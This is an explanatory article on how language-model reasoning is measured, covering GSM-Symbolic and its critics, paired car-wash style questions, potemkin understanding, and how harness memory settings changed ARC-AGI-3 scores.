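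They also wrote harder versions. In one original question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In a harder version, the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. In the hardest version, any bill over $10 also gets a 25% discount, so the call costs $18.

In the version that attracted the most attention, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

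These are the scores of six of the models:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
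| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to replicate steps from their training data. Some results in the table support this better than others. Extra conditions make the questions harder for anyone, so lower scores on those questions needn't involve memory. New names and numbers hardly changed GPT-4o's score, though they did change the scores of several smaller models.

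In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov questioned whether even those smaller falls were real. The score on the original questions comes from only 100 items. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, but the usual margin of error on the first figure is 6.4 points either way, which is more than the 5.9-point fall. When they analysed each model separately, three of the 25 did significantly worse with new names and numbers, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. When they analysed the models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

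Mirzadeh and colleagues had also found it striking that scores varied across the 50 sets of new questions. But some variation is inevitable if a model sometimes makes mistakes. If Phi-3.5-mini had a fixed 82.1% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its scores on sets of 100 questions would be 3.8 points. The actual standard deviation was slightly lower, at 3.4 points.

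In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a reasoner should not be modelled as succeeding with some fixed probability. They argued that a pupil who understands a question should get it right every time, whatever names it uses, and they found that Gemma2-9b was not this consistent even when only the names changed. They accepted that the differences would not be significant under their critics' assumptions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat any unreliability as evidence against it, while their critics allow for a reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes. People make mistakes too, though Mirzadeh and colleagues believe these would be very rare on such simple sums.

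### Whether the new numbers were harder

A simpler problem was that many of the changed numbers were larger. Ivanova and colleagues examined a published template about a child's toys. The original question had 62 toys, but the template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated from separate addition tests that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the question right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall 5.9-point fall, although it comes from a single template.

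Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If each answer contained four equations and errors were independent, that drop in accuracy would reduce the share of answers with no arithmetic mistakes by about two percentage points. Gemma2-9b-it's score fell by eight points, so arithmetic probably explains some of the fall but not most.

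Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the original open models. They confirmed that the new questions contained larger numbers. To separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of leaving the familiar question, they fitted this formula for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·V + b₂·G + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template. G is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, a measure of their size. For the 44 and 58 in the kiwi problem, G is about 3.4. Including u matters because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. If b₁ is clearly negative, a model does worse on altered questions than the size of the numbers can explain.

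Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the altered questions when the analysis left out the term for number size, but only four did when it was included. When Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples, the significant drop disappeared in every new format for five of the eight models. One of the others, Phi-2, no longer showed a drop when it could write code to do the sums, which suggests that its weakness was arithmetic. Another seemed to mix up which number belonged to which object. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on patterns from the training data.

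This is good evidence against a single explanation for all the models, but it does not show that the other 12 were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. All the models had fewer than 30 billion weights, and none was recent.

### Whether the irrelevant clause was irrelevant

The statistical criticism does not apply to the questions with an irrelevant clause, such as the one about kiwis. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on these questions than on the originals. Larger numbers could not explain GPT-4o's fall of 30 points, because they had hardly affected its score.

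Some of the clauses were clearly irrelevant, but others may not have been. One question gives the prices that Liam must pay for school supplies now and adds that, because of inflation, prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview mistakenly took off 10% and answered $261.90. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but the word "if" suggests that the donation matters, and a careful person might subtract it, as o1-preview and o1-mini did.

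In March 2026 a LessWrong post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions from the original templates. Across all 945 questions, scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant, which left only 117 questions. On those, scores fell by between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

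Many of the clauses were rightly rejected. One stated that three of a basketball player's baskets had later been "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the total. An evaluator who still marked the original answer as correct would then penalise a model for reading carefully. A clause about a discount on 50 or more anchors passed because the customer was buying fewer than 50.

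However, if language models tend to treat irrelevant details as important, a model judging which clauses to keep may reject the ones that mislead other models, leaving easier questions. When Opus was the judge, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two judges agreed poorly, but the fall disappeared with either set. This makes the result more convincing, although the judges could share the same bias. The new clauses may also have been easier than Apple's.

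Testing people on the same questions would help a great deal. If most people answered 190 to the kiwi question, its wording could not explain why some models answered 185. If many people subtracted the small kiwis, the question would be a poor test of reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the models with their own expectations of a schoolchild but reported no scores from schoolchildren, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* did not test people either.

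*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses a better-controlled design. It rebuilds the irrelevant clauses with human checks and pairs them with neutral clauses that have the same length and numbers but are less distracting. If a model fails only with the more distracting clauses, neither the extra length nor the extra numbers can explain the failure.

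The original scores no longer describe the strongest models, though The Yale Review repeated the kiwi example in 2026 without mentioning the later criticism. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 questions and found that stronger models handled most changes to format and wording. They did much worse when a question had an impossible premise and the right response was to decline to answer. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes what the problems mean, not just their names and numbers. It illustrates its method with items on which models, including GPT-5, fail more often than on the originals, but items chosen as illustrations don't show how common such failures are.

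### Right answers from unintended rules

Altered questions test a model's method indirectly. Beger and colleagues, who include Mitchell, tested it more directly by asking OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to state the rule behind each puzzle as well as solve it. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

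In one puzzle the solver should return the colour in the middle of a row. The models read the grid as text, with an arbitrary code number for each colour. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort them by code number and return the second. This fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it missed the concept the puzzle was about, which was being in the middle. Beger and colleagues classed such rules as "correct-unintended".

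The models also attempted the puzzles as images. These are the results when they could run Python code:

| Model | Correct grid, from text | Share of those based on an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grid, from image | Intended rule, from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

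People, who worked from images, got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. On the text version, o3 matched people's score but, judging by the rules it gave, used the intended concept less often than people did.

With images, by contrast, the scores understated the models' ability. All three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, so part of their failure came from the auxiliary demand of reading an image. Without code, o3 scored 5.6% from images, far too low to reflect how well it could recognise the concepts.

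A model may not have used the rule it writes down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's textbook explanation of addition showed. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that the model's grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. The rules are therefore fairly good evidence of how a model solved a puzzle, though it could still reach a grid one way and describe another. The rules also varied when the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times. Only about 55% of the eligible puzzles got the same type of rule every time, so the figures describe general tendencies, not a fixed strategy for each puzzle.

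The comparison with people is less certain than the 27% and 7% make it appear. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People solved about 68% of the puzzles in the intended way if all of those rules were intended ones, and about 54% if none were. o3's figure was at most about 55%. People also never saw the code numbers that led the models to use shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might have used some of the same shortcuts if they had been given the text version, which nobody has tested.

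## What a right answer shows: the car-wash question

In February 2026 someone on the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away", and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post spread widely. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who took the answers as proof that AI isn't intelligent and defenders who blamed the question for leaving out too much.

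Both camps were arguing about wrong answers. The right answers are harder to interpret.

### One question, 53 models and 10,000 people

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 of them, and Wunderlich reports the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions. On a single run, 11 models chose to drive. Opper then ran every model ten more times. Five were right all ten times: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right on some runs (GPT-5 on seven), and 33 were wrong on all ten.

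Wunderlich concludes that the correct answer isn't accessible to those 33 models. That goes too far, because one of them, Perplexity's Sonar, had given the correct answer on the earlier single run.

Sonar's one correct answer had nothing to do with where the car was. Its reasoning was that walking burns calories, that producing food causes pollution, and that driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. On the next ten runs it gave the same reasoning but concluded that the user should walk.

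Opper also had the polling company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich had expected more, and notes that GPT-5, with seven right out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But each person answered only once, so the 71.5% might be people who would say "drive" every time, whereas GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question. Most of the other 28.5% probably know that the car has to be at the car wash, and either answered too fast or pictured it as already there.

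### Telling the model more, or making it name the goal

If the question leaves too much unsaid, supplying the missing facts should help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, putting the car wash 100 metres away and running each prompt 20 times:

| Prompt | Runs that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0% |
| With the role of an expert adviser | 0% |
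| Role and facts about the user | 30% |
| Role and a step that names the goal | 85% |
| Role, facts and step | 95% |
| Role, facts, step and further background | 100% |

The facts given to the model included that the user was at home and her car was in the driveway. The model still usually recommended walking, so an unclear question can't be the whole explanation.

The step that names the goal comes from a method for answering job-interview questions, in which the candidate describes the situation, task, action and result. When the prompt included the role and the step, the model wrote a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 successful runs and a task about the person in the three failures. Jo argues that the step works because it makes the model write down the goal before reaching a conclusion. This fits how models generate text, but something else could have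 led the model both to write about the car and to recommend driving. The top three scores are only one to three runs apart, too close to rank those prompts.

The same step did much worse in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 runs with the short prompt. Jo then put the step in the full prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching app. That prompt had more than 60 lines and many other instructions, such as to lead with specifics and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words. The model recommended driving in none of 20 runs with one job candidate's profile filled in, and in six with another profile.

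Jo thinks the longer prompt made the model state its conclusion before reasoning. In a separate manual trial, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the steps, and ended by telling the user to drive. That reply doesn't seem typical, because in the 20 failed runs Jo's scoring program found no sign that the model had taken into account that the car had to be there. Jo didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without the step, so we don't know how much it contributed to the perfect score.

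### Why a correct "drive" is ambiguous

All these tests used only the version of the question in which driving is right. A model might answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to answer "drive" whenever someone asks about walking or driving. Asking whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card would separate the two. That errand doesn't require the car, so only a model with the habit will still answer "drive".

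In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of questions. The two versions in each pair differ in one fact, which changes the right answer. For example, one pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They tested ten models, and each model answered both versions seven times, choosing between two options.

Let p_A be the chance that a model picks the option the hidden requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and p_R the chance that it picks that option when the requirement is absent. Selectivity, the measure that exposed GPT-3's overuse of "yo be real", is then:

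S = p_A − p_R

Paired accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

paired accuracy = (p_A + (1 − p_R)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. Its ordinary accuracy on car-wash questions is perfect, but its selectivity is zero and its paired accuracy is 50%, the same as for a coin. Subtracting paired accuracy from ordinary accuracy shows how much the one-sided test flatters a model:

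p_A − (1 + S) / 2 = (p_R − (1 − p_A)) / 2

Here p_R is how often the model applies a requirement that isn't there, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses a requirement that is there. Ordinary accuracy is therefore too high whenever the model makes the first error more often than the second.

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so p_A = 1.00, but it applied absent ones 18% of the time. Its selectivity is 0.82 and its paired accuracy 0.91. The one-sided test flatters it by (0.18 − 0) / 2, or nine percentage points. It ranks first of the ten models by ordinary accuracy and fourth by paired accuracy:

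| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The one-sided test overstated the accuracy of all ten models by 4 to 11 points, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the gaps. The ranking of the top models is less certain, because Opus led by less than a point on ordinary accuracy and the top four were within about three points of one another on paired accuracy.

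The two errors arguably aren't equally bad. Walking to the car wash to get your car cleaned wastes the trip, while driving there to buy a gift card wastes only some petrol. A person who wants usable advice might therefore reasonably prefer Opus to the models ranked above it. Paired accuracy, however, measures whether the model's choice depends on the requirement, and for that the second version matters as much as the first. Even perfect selectivity wouldn't show how a model makes the choice, since it might have learned to associate couches with vans, and Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour.

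The requirements that models missed were mostly that something be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. This kind of requirement appeared in 16 of the 100 scenarios. Averaged over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for these scenarios and at least 0.92 for every other kind. GPT-5.4 scored 0.47 on them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models said "drive" 46% of the time on average.

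### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues also studied seven models whose probabilities they could read directly. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated a score at each distance d:

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means that the model favours walking. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero, and distance would make no difference. Instead, the car-wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score, and was lower by a roughly constant amount:

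s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, where δ is negative

Needing the car made every model more likely to answer "drive", but at short distances the effect was usually too small to change the answer from "walk". At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash, so even for the car wash it was about 130 times as likely to answer "walk" as "drive". It first favoured driving to the car wash at two kilometres, and to the coffee shop at five.

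If the car wash is far enough away, a model can correctly choose driving without considering the car. When Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an online poll of models, put the car wash 8,500 metres away, one model chose driving because the walk would take several hours.

Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured driving to a car wash 100 metres away. It had little preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving. In an ordinary test, it would have got credit for noticing that the car has to be at the car wash. But in the ten runs Wunderlich reports, where it also had to give a reason, it said "drive" only once.

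These scores measure which word the model would give before writing any reasoning, so they may not describe how it answers when it reasons first. A score that varies with distance also doesn't prove a misunderstanding, because a model could strongly favour driving at 10 metres and favour it even more strongly at 10 kilometres.

### Why the human score is too high

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, but those raters' judgments also helped decide which questions were used. Five people judged each version of a scenario, and Li and colleagues kept the scenario only if at least four agreed on each answer and it met other conditions. This is a sensible way to ensure that the questions have clear answers, but it removes the ones people find confusing and then measures people on the rest.

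To see the size of the effect, suppose five raters each have an 85% chance of giving the expected answer to any question. If we keep only the questions where at least four of them give it, their average rises to 91%, even though they are no better at answering.

The original question might not pass such a filter. If 71.5% of people say "drive", the chance that at least four out of five raters will say so is only 56%. Judging by its identification number, the car-wash scenario was among those that failed the validation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their human score is optimistic and that a separate group of raters would give a fairer one. The finding that nine of the ten models are less selective than people is tentative until someone tests such a group.

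### Do the prompt fixes make models more selective?

A prompt that makes a model answer "drive" more often will raise its score on the car-wash question, whether or not the model has become better at identifying what the task requires. Li and colleagues therefore tried three prompts on both versions of every pair. The prompts were instructions to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. They tested each prompt with four models, for a total of 12 comparisons, and fixed the analysis in advance.

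With 12 comparisons, a useless prompt could easily look effective by luck. The researchers therefore multiplied the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on, before comparing them with the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as large if the prompt makes no difference.) Only the smallest stayed below 0.05, rising from 0.0032 to 0.038, while the next rose from 0.0102 to 0.11. In the comparison that passed, breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by a modest 0.04.

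When prompted to list the necessary conditions, GPT-5.4 kept almost the same ordinary accuracy but applied absent requirements five percentage points more often. The same prompt had raised its score by nine points on an earlier set of 500 questions that were not closely matched pairs. In a test outside the 12 comparisons, DeepSeek R1 was prompted to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It then applied absent requirements 31 points more often, while its ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

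The small effects are surprising because breaking down the goal resembles the step that worked so well for Jo. Jo tested one question that Sonnet 4.5 always got wrong, which left far more room for improvement. But GPT-5.4 also had room to improve, since it missed the requirement about half the time in the 16 scenarios where something had to be at the destination. If the prompt had fixed those errors, the model's ordinary accuracy would have risen by more than eight points, but it rose by less than half a point.

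The answer format may have contributed. The models had to put their choice on the first line, so any steps they listed in the reply came after it. Jo blames this order for the failures with the long prompt. Some models reason before they start the reply, so the order can't explain every result. Jo never tried the gift-card version, so we don't know whether naming the goal made Sonnet 4.5 more selective about when to recommend driving or just more likely to recommend it.

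Graders can be one-sided in the same way. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of answers and gave it a note about each scenario's requirement, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle. In scenarios where the requirement had been removed, it graded 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the note, it graded all 480 answers in the sample accurately.

### Whether fame has spoiled the question

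Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says that the car-wash question no longer works as a test because it is on Reddit: "It's been learned." In a later poll, Opper found that all six models chose to drive. The answer from Perplexity's Sonar Pro mentioned that most AI models fail the "car wash test", so the model had clearly found or learned something about the question. GPT-5.2, which was wrong ten times out of ten in February, chose to drive in another Opper poll. We can't tell from a single vote whether it had learned the answer, had different settings or was lucky.

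Some models still make this mistake. In a poll by Opper that gave the distance as 50 yards, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended walking. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, Grok, Sonnet and Kimi argued for walking until Gemini pointed out that the car would be left behind.

The best evidence that the famous question has become too easy comes from GPT-5.4's results. It chose to drive in two of these polls, but in July 2026 its answers met the requirement only 47% of the time in the less familiar scenarios where something had to be at the destination. Paired items partly guard against memorised answers, because a model that has only memorised "drive" will also recommend driving to buy the gift card.

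Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested somewhat newer models on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, padded with numbers that make them look like calculation problems. Some involve fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the items and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%. GLM-5.1 passed 27%, and on another 44% it recognised the problem but complied anyway.

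These percentages don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had already failed. Every request also contained a trap, so a model that treated every request as if it had one would do well. No published study seems to have tested the models released in November 2026 on the car-wash question or on paired versions of it.

### When a correct definition is evidence of understanding

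If someone can explain what a haiku is, we usually assume that they can recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what justifies this assumption and whether it holds for language models. They argue that the assumption is justified for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write faulty haikus to match, so a correct definition rules out that mistake.

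The argument can be made exact. Let f be an interpretation of a concept, a rule that marks every possible definition or example as valid or invalid. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and H the set of interpretations that people might hold. A small set of questions K is a "keystone" if, for every f in H:

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in K implies f = f*

An exam built on such questions works for people because their interpretations belong to H. A language model's interpretation might fall outside H, in which case the model could answer every question in K correctly and still be wrong about other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham Potemkin villages.

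Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time, and then had to use the concepts they had defined. They failed 40% of the time when writing an example, 40% when editing one, and about 28% when judging whether an example fit the concept, where guessing would fail half the time. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

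For the judging task, Mancoridis and colleagues double the failure rate to 0.55 so that guessing scores 1. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger, and halves the rates for all three tasks. But the paper doubled only the judging rate, so the post understates the other two. The doubled rate also has a natural meaning, because it equals 1 − S if half the examples are genuine. That puts the models' selectivity at 0.45.

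The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that the tasks were too hard by giving examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter test that required several correct judgements as well as the definition, and models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples. This makes it less likely that a single definition was just too little evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show how people would have done.

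The car-wash survey is a reason to want that baseline, because more than a quarter of respondents said "walk" even though they surely know what a car wash is for. A person can also define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one in iambic pentameter, so the writing task tests skill as well as understanding. The formal argument depends on a model having one fixed interpretation, but the same model may call an example valid on one run and invalid on the next.

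Mancoridis and colleagues tested models for inconsistency by asking them to produce an example of a concept, or something that wasn't one, and then asking in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, less than 2%. These models are now old, and the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones. Whatever the rates, a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, because a model has read far more definitions than any student could memorise.

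*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on deliberately falsified definitions. None of the models caught the error in 69 of them, though some of the changes were subtle enough to fool people too. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. The study suggests that a model with broad knowledge may fill in what a definition leaves out and so overlook the omission. Sometimes a model identified the flaw while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. Similarly, in the test Wunderlich describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, then recommended walking.

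## Thinking time, tools, memory and scoring

The car-wash question takes one reply, but many tasks take hundreds, and from one reply to the next a language model has only the text that its harness passes back. The same model can therefore fail a task under one harness and succeed under another, even if the wording and scoring stay the same.

### How a harness can make an able model fail

At each step of a long task, the harness sends the model the instructions, a record of earlier steps and the current state of the task. It then finds the action in the model's reply, carries it out and adds the result to the record.

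Test designers also have to choose how to identify the action in a model's reply. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, which tests models on a set of games, lets the model name its action in ordinary text or in a structured format. If a structured reply is invalid, the model gets another try. A stricter harness could count the same reply as a lost turn.

The record of earlier steps causes more trouble. Suppose a model works out on its twelfth move that stepping on a grey tile opens a gate. If the harness saves the moves but discards the reasoning, the model's input on the thirteenth move includes the step onto the tile but not the rule it worked out. The model has to work out the rule again and may fail.

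A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record is too long for the window, the harness has to shorten the record. If it cuts the oldest entries first, the model loses what it learned at the start, which in a game is often the rules.

A model that reaches its token limit while still reasoning gives no answer, and a scoring program will normally mark the blank as wrong. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, unfinished tasks count as incorrect.

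More thinking time often raises a model's score, but it costs more. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Both scores were correct, but a reader who saw only one could not tell how much the extra computing mattered.

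### The games and the scoring of ARC-AGI-3

The dispute over harnesses became most heated over ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a test of how efficiently a player learns something unfamiliar. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a click, and gets no instructions or stated goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

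The foundation published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So its claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games means that some people finished each game, not that a typical person would finish them all.

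The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the model's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%, though in practice the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human median. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning does not lower the score.

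Later levels carry more weight. With five levels scoring s₁ to s₅:

game score = (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + 3·s₃ + 4·s₄ + 5·s₅) / 15

A model that finished only the first level of such a game, at human speed, would score 1/15, or 6.7%. At launch, the leading models scored far lower: 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok-4.20. They were mostly failing the tutorials, or finishing them very slowly.

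All four had the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt ended with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so a model could leave notes for itself, but its private reasoning was not part of the reply.

The foundation chose this bare set-up to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers who built software around it. In one variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that models could read the boards and send moves well enough, and that a handcrafted harness helps with some games but not generally.

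The first conclusion is solid, but the second is less certain because neither game is among the three that the paper lists as targets for the harness builders. The 97.1% may therefore reflect partial transfer. The experiment also concerned harnesses that contained strategies, so it provides little evidence about a harness that only lets a model remember more.

### The missing memory of GPT-5.6 Sol

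Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. ARC Prize then reworded the standard prompt to invite models more openly to carry notes forward, and its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a record of 1.5%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* attributes that low score to the test, which looks easy to people but requires a fluid kind of intelligence that AI struggles with.

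OpenAI's engineers found a second explanation in the logs. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans that had led to those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allows about 42 boards, and a long game can run well past 42 moves.

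The engineers changed both settings, keeping the reasoning from turn to turn and replacing the cut-off with compaction, which gives the model a summary of the older part of the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to make sense of the game from scratch.

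"Tripled" refers to those two figures. The 7.8% came from the semi-private games, so comparing it with 38.3% exaggerates the effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison has the same problem, because Opus got its score with the official harness and on different games. It is unclear which games are harder, since ARC Prize's paper describes the public ones as easier and its testing policy describes them as harder.

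OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but its explanation is plausible, and the comparison used the same model and games throughout. The explanation doesn't account for the whole shortfall, because even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the average human tester, whose score on the public games OpenAI estimates at 48%.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but called general-purpose settings that any customer can use "fair game". He acknowledged that different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

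### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, which differ in how they manage the model's memory and in who designed that method. Its testing policy describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every provider, in which the model can carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management designed by the model's developer. It compacts long conversations and can preserve the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. By default, neither harness gives the model a code interpreter or web search.

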